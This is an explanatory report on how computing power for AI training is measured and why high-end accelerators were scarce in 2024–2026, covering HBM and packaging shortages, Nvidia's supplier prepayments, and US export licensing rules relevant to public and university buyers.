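# Government and university access to scarce AI chips, and the training of domestic language models

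## What AI accelerators are and how computing power is counted

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built for the arithmetic of machine learning. The best-known examples are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company Nvidia and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them on thousands or tens of thousands of accelerators at once. Most of these chips belong to large companies, chiefly American ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) compiled data on about 500 large AI machines and found that companies' share of the total computing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. These percentages are rough because the dataset covers only an estimated 10–20% of world capacity.

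Many governments now buy, rent or subsidise accelerators for researchers and domestic firms, often hoping to produce a national language model. Judging such a plan requires comparing the computing power it provides with what a model needs, and the units for both are easy to confuse.

### What an accelerator does

A language model is a neural network made up of billions of numbers, called parameters, which determine what text the model produces in response to a given input. Training and running the model both consist almost entirely of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Each matrix multiplication breaks down into many small multiplications and additions, most of which do not depend on one another, so a suitable chip can do thousands of them at once.

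An ordinary processor (CPU) is poorly suited to this work. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that, for each calculation, a CPU loads values from memory, performs the calculation and stores the result back in memory. Memory is slow compared with arithmetic, so the CPU spends much of its time fetching values. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units in one processor and runs a typical training workload about ten times as fast as a CPU. In a TPU, each multiplier in a grid passes its result directly to the next, without accessing memory during a matrix multiplication. This specialised design means a TPU cannot run general software such as a word processor.

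The two designs have grown closer, because Nvidia now builds dedicated matrix units, called Tensor Cores, into its GPUs. In Nvidia's H100, the industry's common yardstick, each processor block performs 4,096 operations per clock cycle on its Tensor Cores and 256 on its general-purpose units, according to *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by the Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026). Pilz and colleagues look for matrix units when deciding whether an unfamiliar chip counts as an AI chip, along with number formats common in AI training, very fast memory (usually high-bandwidth memory, stacked beside the processor), and evidence that somebody has trained a notable model on the chip.

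### Why training takes thousands of linked chips

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second, much as a volume of water is measured in litres and its flow in litres per minute. Many writers use "FLOPs" for both, as Austin, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn in *How to Scale Your Model*, an online textbook from Google DeepMind.

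One of its chapters, *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs*, uses the example of Llama 3 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters that Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training it takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single TPU v5p, rated at 4.59 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, would need 435 years to do this, even running nonstop at full speed. A block of 8,960 such chips, running at 40% of their rated speed, would need about 44 days. Just 225 chips would have enough memory for the run, but they would take about 1,750 days, or nearly five years, so developers use large clusters mainly to shorten training rather than to gain memory.

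Each of those thousands of chips computes its share of a training step, and the chips must then combine their results before starting the next. Once this exchange takes longer than the arithmetic, adding chips brings little further gain, so accelerators come with special fast connections. Nvidia lists 900 gigabytes per second for the H100's direct link to other GPUs, compared with 128 for the standard connection inside a server. Google joins up to 9,216 of its Ironwood TPUs in a single "pod", according to *A developer's guide to training with Ironwood TPUs* (Yu and Berry, 2026). Speed also depends on where the chips sit within a cluster. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a two- to threefold slowdown when machines are assigned at random on a 512-GPU cluster.

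If a public programme spreads a thousand accelerators over fifty universities instead of putting them in one hall, they can serve fifty research groups well but still be close to useless for one large training run. Poor networking within a single site is easier to fix, since Pilz and colleagues estimate that new network equipment costs about 10–20% of the price of the whole machine. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both trained large models across several campuses, but this depends on the capacity of the links between the sites.

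### Utilisation and GPU-hours

No training run reaches the speed printed on the specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of the rated speed that a run achieves:

utilisation = (tokens processed per second × FLOP needed per token) ÷ rated FLOP per second

Engineers call this model FLOPs utilisation, or MFU. It differs from the "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software often displays. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that a chip held up by slow memory can show high GPU utilisation while its MFU drops.

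Good utilization is around 40%. Pedersen and colleagues give 35–50% as the healthy range, but training runs on a group of Nvidia's internal clusters they reviewed averaged only about 20% over two weeks. A new national team should probably not budget for 40% from the first day if Nvidia's engineers can fall that far short on their own hardware. Reported figures can also be too high. One job on 288 GPUs appeared to reach 54%, among the best in the fleet, but hardware counters put it at 26% because the software had overcounted the operations the model required.

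Public programmes and cloud companies usually hand out computing time in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour, so a million GPU-hours could mean 1,000 chips for six weeks or 114 chips for a year. The unit is silent on which chip the user gets and how well the user runs it, and both are necessary to convert it into FLOP. For an H100 the conversion goes as follows:

- The rated speed, for 16-bit numbers, is 989 trillion (9.89 × 10¹⁴) FLOP per second.
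- An hour has 3,600 seconds, so one GPU-hour at full speed yields 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.
- At 40% utilisation, the useful yield is 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

A grant of one million H100-hours therefore provides about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation. Repeating the Llama 3 70B training run would take about 4.4 million H100-hours at that rate, and 8.8 million at the 20% utilisation that Nvidia found on its own clusters.

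### Number precision and the H100-equivalent

The result of that calculation depends heavily on its use of 16-bit numbers. A computer can store a number with more or fewer digits, just as π can be written as 3.14159265 or 3.14. Shorter numbers take less memory and circuitry, so the same chip can handle more of them per second. Scientific simulation often needs 64-bit numbers. AI training mostly used 32-bit numbers until the 2010s, moved to 16-bit in the late 2010s, and has since been shifting towards 8-bit.

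Manufacturers add a further complication by quoting speeds "with sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips half of the multiplications because half the numbers in a matrix are zeros in a set pattern. Tübingen ML Cloud's *H100* (2026), a reference page for users of a German university cluster, marks these figures and notes that the values without sparsity are half as large. The same 10,000 chips can thus appear under very different totals:

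| Number format | One H100 (trillion FLOP per second) | 10,000 H100s (10¹⁸ FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 67 | 0.67 |
| 16-bit | 989 | 9.9 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 | 19.8 |
| 8-bit | 1,979 | 19.8 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 | 39.6 |

The largest total is almost sixty times the smallest for the same hardware. When a ministry announces a machine of "20 exaFLOPS" (20 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second) without giving the precision, nobody can tell how many chips it has bought.

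To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's speed by that of an H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, uses 8-bit speeds without sparsity where a chip supports them, so Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit speeds instead, because few developers trained at 8 bits in the earlier years of their data. By that measure, the TPU v5p from the Llama example counts as 0.46 of an H100, and the block of 8,960 as about 4,200 H100-equivalents. Both choices are reasonable, but totals from the two methods cannot simply be added together.

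An H100-equivalent measures only rated arithmetic speed. AMD's MI300X has a higher rated speed than the H100, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large-scale training because of its software. Pilz and colleagues, who cite that assessment, expect similar shortfalls on Chinese chips because their software is less mature than Nvidia's.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and inference

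Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. It needs one large, tightly linked block of chips for weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as legal documents or text in a particular language. It can need much less hardware, and a university group can often do it with a modest allocation (a fixed grant of chips or GPU-hours for a limited time).

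Training after pretraining can also take a lot of computing power. Developers now commonly add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the scores are used to adjust its parameters. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens and then trained with reinforcement learning for four weeks on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 chips. If all the chips ran throughout, that stage alone took about seven million GPU-hours, compared with 4.4 million H100-hours in the Llama example, and the GB300 is a much faster chip than the H100.

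Inference means running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. Unlike training, it continues for as long as people use the model, and it grows with the number of users. Separate groups of chips can serve separate users, so there is less need for one giant cluster. Memory speed often matters more than arithmetic speed. Nvidia's H20 has about a seventh of the H100's raw computing power, but Pilz and colleagues note that it matches the H100 on some inference workloads because of its high memory bandwidth. A stock of chips with a low total in H100-equivalents may therefore be adequate for a public chatbot.

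A country can also skip pretraining by starting from an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters others can download), such as Beam. Anyone with enough hardware can run or fine-tune such a model without access to the data or the cluster used to train it.

### Four meanings of "having compute"

When a politician says that a country has 10,000 accelerators, the claim can mean that the chips are located there, that the country owns them, that its people are allowed to use them, or that it could keep using them if a supplier or a foreign government objected. Often only some of these are true.

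Chips on national soil are the easiest to count. They fall under the host state's jurisdiction, but a foreign company may well run them. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, which accounted for 48% of the investment value. Among projects with reported AI uses, the US share of value was 56%. These are first estimates, because the paper identifies no operator for projects worth 36% of the total, but they are high enough to show that a chip's location does not establish who controls it.

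Chips attributed to a country may belong to its companies rather than its government. Epoch AI's figures for China, for example, refer to Chinese companies, not the Chinese state. Nvidia uses "sovereign AI" for investments that governments outside the US support or facilitate. Such sales made up about 15% of its AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of these chips.

Users don't need to own the hardware. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent most of their computing power from cloud companies. Researchers with a public allocation also use hardware they don't own, on a smaller scale. Chinese companies that could not legally buy an advanced Nvidia chip could still rent time on one, as TechSpot explains in *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

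The same case shows how quickly permission to use chips can be withdrawn. In November 2026, Morales reported in *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026) that the US Commerce Department had issued interim regulations against the use of advanced American computing technology by "foreign actors", and that Nvidia had told customers they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients. Chips owned by non-US companies can also be subject to US checks. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require some cloud providers outside the US to run a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips for American auditors.

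Verifying a chip's location is very different from switching it off, and Nvidia says it wants no "kill switches" in its products. Campaigners disagree about whether US legislation is heading towards them. The CAIS Action Fund points out in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text disclaims any requirement for a kill switch. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the bill, objects in *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* that it would order officials to assess whether to add one. Both can be right, because a bill can order a study of kill switches without requiring them.

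For most countries, a legal order to a cloud company is the more likely danger. Microsoft and Amazon Web Services have promised to contest any order to suspend their services in Europe. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) interprets such promises as an admission that the services remain exposed to US jurisdiction.

The case for spending public money on accelerators to build a national language model depends on four claims: the government or university can obtain the chips, there are enough of them to train a useful model, the resulting model is domestic, and the country gains capability or independence as a result. Any of the first three can hold while the next fails. A state might secure 2,000 chips and find them too few for the model it has announced. It might have plenty of chips but use them to fine-tune a foreign open-weight model.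 Or it might pretrain its own model at home on machines it could not replace without another government's consent.

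## Why high-end chips are scarce

Before a government or university can train anything, it has to find somebody with accelerators to sell. In 2026 this was difficult, and the usual explanation is that the chips are scarce. That word covers three different problems:

- **Component shortage.** Factories cannot make enough of some part that every accelerator needs. This caps the number of accelerators in the world until new factories open.
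- **Reserved capacity.** Factories are producing, but earlier customers have contracts for the output. A new buyer has to wait, or persuade somebody further ahead to give up a place.
- **Unaffordable price.** A seller has chips ready to deliver, but they cost more than the buyer's budget allows.

If the only obstacle is price, a buyer with enough money can get chips immediately. If capacity is already reserved, money may help if an earlier customer is willing to sell its place. If components are missing, more money can't provide them until somebody has built a factory to make them. Separately, legal limits on who may buy can stop a sale even when chips are plentiful.

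### From wafer to finished accelerator

Factories make an accelerator's processors, called logic dies, on 12-inch silicon wafers, each of which yields dozens of usable dies. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced logic. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components puts TSMC's share of world capacity at about 90% (range 85–95%). Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for newer generations. Leading accelerators in 2025 used the 5 nm and 3 nm generations, for which Epoch AI estimates typical prices of $17,500 and $20,000 per wafer. Usually 50–85% of the dies on such a wafer pass testing, and large dies fail more often than small ones.

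The processor needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the US. Newer accelerators tend to have more of it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 gigabytes, the later H200 has 141 and the B300 has 288, so the memory for 1,000 H100s would supply only about 280 B300s.

TSMC then joins the processor and memory in a process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains, TSMC places the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that contains the wiring between them. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A failed package is expensive because TSMC has to discard the processor and memory with it. In the older version of the process, 95–99% of packages work. The share is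 still somewhat lower in the version for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B300.

The package also needs a substrate, a small multilayer board that connects it to the rest of the server. The insulating material is Ajinomoto Build-up Film (ABF). Substrate makers include Ibiden in Japan, Samsung Electro-Mechanics in South Korea, and Unimicron and Kinsus in Taiwan. Specialist companies such as Taiwan's KYEC test the chips.

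Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes an accelerator's logic about ten weeks before the accelerator is sold, and that packaging happens about eight weeks before the sale. A surplus of one input can't make up for a shortage of another, so output depends on whichever input is in shortest supply.

### Which components ran short in 2024 and 2025

Chip designers do not publish how many accelerators they make or how many parts they use. Epoch AI therefore estimates the demand for each component and its total supply, and divides one by the other.

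For demand, it starts with company revenue and estimated prices to work out how many chips each designer sold. It adds chips that the designer had made but not yet sold, including some that export controls had stranded, and then multiplies by the parts each chip needs. For packaging, the calculation is:

packaging wafers used = chips made ÷ (packages per wafer × share of packages that work)

Epoch AI estimates the supply of logic wafers by dividing TSMC's reported revenue from each generation of logic by the price of a wafer. For packaging capacity, it takes industry analysts' year-end figures and assumes a straight line between them. For memory, it uses the dollar value of the market, which Micron put at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. It gives each uncertain number a range and repeats the calculation with many random draws from those ranges.

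Using this method, Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's advanced packaging and HBM by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Its later estimates, which assume a shorter delay between making the logic and selling the chip, are similar, at about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10–11% for logic.

A high share does not by itself prove a shortage. HBM and CoWoS have few uses outside AI, so these four companies would probably take most of the output even if there were plenty. The changes over time are more informative:

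| Share of world supply used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| High-bandwidth memory | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging was the scarcest input in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC expanded its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025, and the shortage eased.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) became scarcer. Chinese companies had stockpiled it before US export controls took effect at the end of December 2024, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million stacks that month. The controls then closed the Chinese market, but American designers were moving to chips with much more memory and soon absorbed the supply. By May 2026 all three HBM manufacturers had effectively sold out. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines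 at SK Hynix and for the ASML lithography machines that print the circuits. These offers are probably the best evidence of a true component shortage, since customers would have little reason to finance a factory if they could get the memory by bidding more.

The supply of logic wafers was less of a constraint. TSMC's advanced factories were busy, but most of their output went into phones, personal computers and other products. An AI chip designer could get more wafers by outbidding a phone maker, without waiting for a new factory.

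The quarterly figures are uncertain. Estimated supply and demand for packaging were almost equal in early 2025, so a small error could change which was larger, and the memory figure for late 2025 depends on assumptions about what Nvidia had in stock. The annual estimates are more reliable. For example, Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69%, and the market research firm TrendForce puts it at 68%.

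The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs grew from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Packaging limited production for part of that time, even though its share of costs was much smaller than memory's and fell from 19% to 15%.

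Nvidia got most of the additional memory. Its HBM use rose from about $8.4 billion in 2024 to $24.3 billion in 2025, while the whole market grew from $18 billion to $35 billion. That left $9.6 billion for everybody else in 2024 and $10.7 billion in 2025, so a company designing a rival accelerator would have found little more memory on the market than the year before.

### The shortage spreads in 2026

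In May 2026 Epoch AI expected advanced logic to become a more serious bottleneck, because new accelerators such as Nvidia's Rubin were moving to the 3 nm process. This seems to have happened by September, when *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that TSMC's 3 nm, 2 nm and CoWoS capacity were all in short supply. Chen's supply-chain sources said that Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced capacity, and that Amazon's chip division had recently obtained more at 3 nm. *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain* (Chen, 2026) reported that some of the unmet demand had already moved to other factories and packaging companies by July.

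TSMC told investors on 15 October that demand exceeded supply even after it had examined its customers' finances, their progress in building data centres and the electricity available to them. It had sent its own teams to the US to check. Reports of its outlook differ. The Korean article *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. The Chinese article *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that chief executive C.C. Wei said he could not tell whether the gap would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC was expanding.

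TSMC plans to spend $60–64 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, and to build 13 factories for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next few years, plus five or six abroad. But *台积电法说会* (张) reports that an extra 3 nm factory announced at the October meeting will start mass production only in the first half of 2028. A second factory in Arizona, whose building is already complete, should start in the third quarter of 2027. So an order placed in 2026 cannot quickly increase the supply of chips, however much the customer offers.

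Memory also remained scarce. In August 2026, I-Connect007 carried a TrendForce forecast that supplies of DRAM, the memory used to make HBM, would stay tight through 2027. The shortage had prompted Nvidia to reduce the amount of HBM planned for its Rubin Ultra accelerator. Since even Nvidia, the largest buyer, could not get all it wanted, price alone probably does not explain the shortage.

Substrates, a minor item in Epoch AI's cost estimates, had also become a constraint. Wang (2026) reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate capacity fills* that by August, Nvidia, AMD and the hyperscalers (the largest data-centre operators) had secured ABF substrate capacity through 2028 and were asking suppliers to plan for 2029 and 2030.

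### How large buyers reserve capacity

A component manufacturer takes a risk when it builds a factory for AI chips, because demand may have fallen by the time the factory opens. A large customer can take on part of that risk. It can pay in advance, which gives the manufacturer money for construction and the customer a claim on future output. It can also contract to buy a set amount over several years, or invest directly in a production line that will serve it alone. These arrangements make new factories possible, but they also commit much of the output before other customers can bid for it.

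Nvidia has done this on a very large scale. In July 2026 it signed a $1.5 billion, multi-year agreement with the US packaging company Amkor (Evertiq, *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement*, 2026). The deal included a prepayment for expanding US capacity (Hsiao, *Amkor, Nvidia widen AI packaging partnership as US capacity expands*, 2026). On 21 October Nvidia announced plans with Amkor and five other suppliers. The terms below come from 杨's *英伟达携手六大供应链伙伴扩产* (2026) and, for Samsung's joint investment, from Evertiq's *Nvidia and Samsung Electro-Mechanics co-invest in ABF substrate capacity* (2026).

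| Supplier | Product | Arrangement with Nvidia | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibiden | Substrates | Multibillion-dollar prepayment | Plant in Japan grows to three times its present capacity; increase begins in early 2028 |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | Substrates | Joint investment in dedicated lines | Some output at once; by 2028 Nvidia takes a significant share of the company's total |
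| Unimicron | Substrates | Capacity reservation | New output from the second quarter of 2027; full production in mid-2028 |
| Amkor | Interposer wafers for packaging | Joint expansion plan in South Korea | Increase of more than 300% by the end of 2028 |
| KYEC | Testing | $1.1 billion prepayment | New US site begins mass production in April 2027 |
| SPIL | Optical parts for fast connections | Joint expansion plan in Taiwan | 15-fold increase by mid-2027, then a doubling by the end of 2028 |

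Together, the three substrate agreements should raise the capacity available for Nvidia's products to 2.5 times the current level within three years. In November Nvidia added an agreement with Kinsus, which plans to expand the substrate capacity dedicated to Nvidia more than 3.5-fold. Production should begin in the second half of 2027, and the additional capacity is due in the third quarter of 2028. As a result of such deals, Nvidia has reserved capacity at nearly every stage of the supply chain, according to *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026). AMD has also invested, and *AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) describes the two companies as competing for control of manufacturing as well as on chip design.

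These are only part of Nvidia's obligations. GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* says the company had committed $279 billion to supply and capacity as of its August 2026 results. That is more than five times what the four leading designers together spent on chip components in 2025, although the commitments run over several years and probably cover more than components.

Nvidia also helps its biggest customers pay. Fortune (2026) reports that it could owe up to $108.5 billion under guarantees, about $105 billion of which supports an Ohio campus that will house Nvidia hardware leased to OpenAI. Such guarantees let lenders finance projects they might otherwise consider too risky. Nvidia has also announced investments of nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers, and enlisted private investment firms to raise over $500 billion more for AI infrastructure. Tunguz, who writes a blog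 on technology investment, notes that Nvidia's average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days in one quarter. Nvidia's finance chief attributed this to longer payment terms on large, multi-quarter agreements with certain customers that have investment-grade credit ratings.

A national government may have a better credit rating than many of these customers, but it often can't buy in the same way. A parliament that approves money one year at a time may not let a ministry promise payments for three years. Public tenders take months, during which the price or delivery date can change. A university is also at a disadvantage because its order is small and its grant may expire before the chips arrive. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE advised companies that annual planning was the wrong time frame for AI capacity. It recommended multi-year commitments, contracts for named quantities, and an agreed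 fallback, such as Nvidia's older Blackwell chips in place of the new Vera Rubin generation. Public buyers could use the same methods where their budget rules permit.

How much Nvidia's reservations hurt a public buyer depends on what it wants to buy. A ministry ordering Nvidia chips may benefit, since the prepayments increase the number that Nvidia can make, and Nvidia sells to governments. A state developing its own accelerator is in a worse position, because it must compete with Nvidia for the same substrates and packaging. The supplier deals show that much of the next two years' production is already claimed before new buyers arrive. They don't show how Nvidia divides finished chips among its customers, so they can't be used to work out how many months a particular ministry or university will wait.

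### Does rapid growth end the scarcity?

High-end chips are scarce even though the supply of accelerators is growing very fast. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023.

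Chips can be scarce even when supply is growing, if demand grows faster. Taipei Times' *Nvidia to expand capacity through next year* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in June 2026 that the company had doubled its capacity for the second half of the year, but that "capacity is tight all over the supply chain". In August, Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. The company forecast further growth of about 70% in its 2028 financial year, which falls mostly in calendar 2027, and said that supply limited this forecast.

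Nvidia and TSMC profit from the impression that their products are hard to get, so their statements about shortages deserve some caution. Their behaviour is better evidence, because Nvidia would be unlikely to prepay billions for substrates it could easily buy later, or to redesign an accelerator around a memory shortage that did not exist.

Growth in chip supply can end the scarcity for buyers whose needs are fixed. If a university wants the equivalent of 1,000 H100s, its order's share of the world's quarterly sales falls by a factor of 2.5 each year. The same growth can leave a government no better off if it wants to keep up with the leading AI companies, because its target rises with their purchases.

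A small buyer can generally get chips by paying enough. Even in a severe shortage, 1,000 accelerators are a tiny part of the world's output, and somebody will usually sell that many at a high enough premium, or rent them out. Older models are easier still to get. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025, while memory for newer chips was running out. A national order for 10,000 would have been 1.4% of that stock. Nvidia probably intended the chips for China, pending permission to export them, so other governments might not have been able to get them at a good price. Still, the stockpile shows that a shortage of the newest accelerators can coincide with a surplus of the previous generation.

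The objection fails for buyers as a whole. If HBM manufacturers have sold out, a higher bid moves memory from one accelerator designer to another without increasing the total supply. High prices encourage new factories, but the dates in Nvidia's agreements show how long this takes. The component shortage is therefore real for the newest chips. 张's *英伟达与供应链伙伴扩大产能，未来三年基板产能计划提升至2.5倍* forecasts substantial relief in 2027 and 2028 as the new capacity opens. That seems plausible for substrates and testing, but less certain for logic and memory, where TSMC and TrendForce expected supply to remain tight in 2027.

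Reserved capacity also remains a cause of scarcity when an order is large or urgent. A buyer who wants 100,000 of the newest accelerators next quarter would have to displace customers with signed contracts, several of which have more money than most governments can spend on computing. This kind of scarcity could end quite suddenly. Asian chip shares fell in October 2026 amid doubts about whether AI companies could keep financing their data centres. If some of those companies cancelled their orders, the capacity they had reserved would become available long before any new factory opened. Public buyers with cash might then benefit, while Nvidia would have to honour its guarantees.

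For most ministries and universities, high-end chips are scarce because of their price. SiliconANGLE puts Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity at about $18 billion for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, $25 billion for Grace Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. At the Vera Rubin rate, a 5-megawatt site would bring Nvidia about $200 million, and the buyer would also have to pay for the building and electricity. Five megawatts is modest by commercial standards, but it was enough in August 2026 for the largest cluster of Nvidia's HGX B300 systems in Taiwan. Newer chips do more work per unit of electricity, and the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability is falling, but filling the same data centre with the latest hardware costs much more than it did with earlier generations.

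Components account for only a small part of a high-end chip's price. Nvidia spent about $13 billion on chip components in the last quarter of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its data-centre sales in the quarter it reported in August 2026 were $89 billion. The periods differ and the sales include networking equipment, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that demand and Nvidia's strong market position affect the price more than component costs do. Public buyers have some protection from these pressures if they can accept older chips or later delivery, but very little if they have promised voters the newest chips by a fixed date.

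## Export rules and who may buy

A public buyer can often get round a shortage by accepting an older chip or a later delivery, but neither helps if the US government refuses to allow the sale. TSMC makes most accelerators in Taiwan, but the "foreign direct product rule" extends US export controls to chips that foreign factories make with American technology. An Nvidia chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia can therefore need US permission even if it never enters the United States.

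### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes these rules and issues the licences. A licence allows an exporter to supply stated goods to a stated buyer. Companies may also need one to send chips from one foreign country to another (a reexport) or to pass them between companies within one foreign country (an in-country transfer). Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination, who owns the buyer and the intended use.

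For the chip, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = rated speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

The TPP calculation ignores sparsity and uses the number format that gives the highest result. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 1,979 trillion 8-bit ones, and both give a TPP of about 15,800. Quoting a chip's 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed can therefore double its exaFLOPS figure but not its TPP. The strictest category, 3A090.a, covers data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers some slower chips that have a high TPP for their area, since a buyer could otherwise combine many small ones.

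BIS sorts destination countries into lettered groups. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Restrictions depend on a buyer's ownership as well as its location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany faces much the same restrictions as its parent.

BIS also publishes how it will judge applications. Under a "presumption of denial", it expects to refuse unless the applicant shows why it should not. Under "case-by-case review", it considers the details of each application without that expectation. Approval can come with conditions on security, who uses the chips and resale. Some buyers can get approval in advance. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* describes a scheme that BIS opened to foreign data centres in October 2024. Data centres that met strict physical security and cybersecurity requirements could receive chips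 under one general authorisation, without a separate licence for each shipment.

### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

In its last days, the Biden administration tried to turn these partial controls into a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025. Its main parts, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), were a licence requirement for advanced chips in every country, new exceptions to that requirement, and the first controls on the parameters of closed AI models. Most companies had until 15 May to comply.

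The rule divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 18 close allies and partners | Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, UK | Largely exempt |
| Most other countries | India, Poland, Singapore, Saudi Arabia, United Arab Emirates | National cap of 790 million TPP for 2025–2027 |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia | Presumption of denial |

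The national cap equalled about 50,000 H100s. BIS set it in total processing performance (TPP), so a country buying faster chips would have reached it with fewer chips. Approved data-centre companies could build beyond the cap if they met security requirements and limits on how much of their capacity they placed in each country.

Small orders had their own exception. A buyer outside the embargoed group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up the national cap. The Biden administration expected this to cover most orders from universities, hospitals and research organisations. A university buying 200 H100s for its own cluster would have been well under the limit, but a government planning a national site with 60,000 would have needed a special arrangement.

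The caps never took effect. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, after industry and allied governments protested. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that companies were unsure during that time which parts were still valid. Articles that describe the three groups as current law are out of date.

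### Who needs a licence in late 2026

Two sets of regulations now matter most. One, from January 2026, governs sales of the H200 and slower chips to China. The other took effect on 19 November 2026, and Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives its text. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, restores earlier licence requirements for several country groups, and adds five countries that BIS considers likely routes for smuggling. Together they produce this position:

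| Buyer | Licence needed? | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Company in China or Macau | Yes | Case-by-case review for the H200 and slower chips if shipped from the US; otherwise presumption of denial |
| Chinese-owned company elsewhere | Yes | Presumption of denial |
| Data centre in any country that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies | Yes | Case-by-case review |
| Gulf states | Yes | Approval of individual buyers |
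| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Yes, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the US | Suppliers using the American exemption must report their sales |
| India and most US allies, such as Germany and Japan | Not for ordinary sales | Rules on Chinese ownership and remote access still apply |

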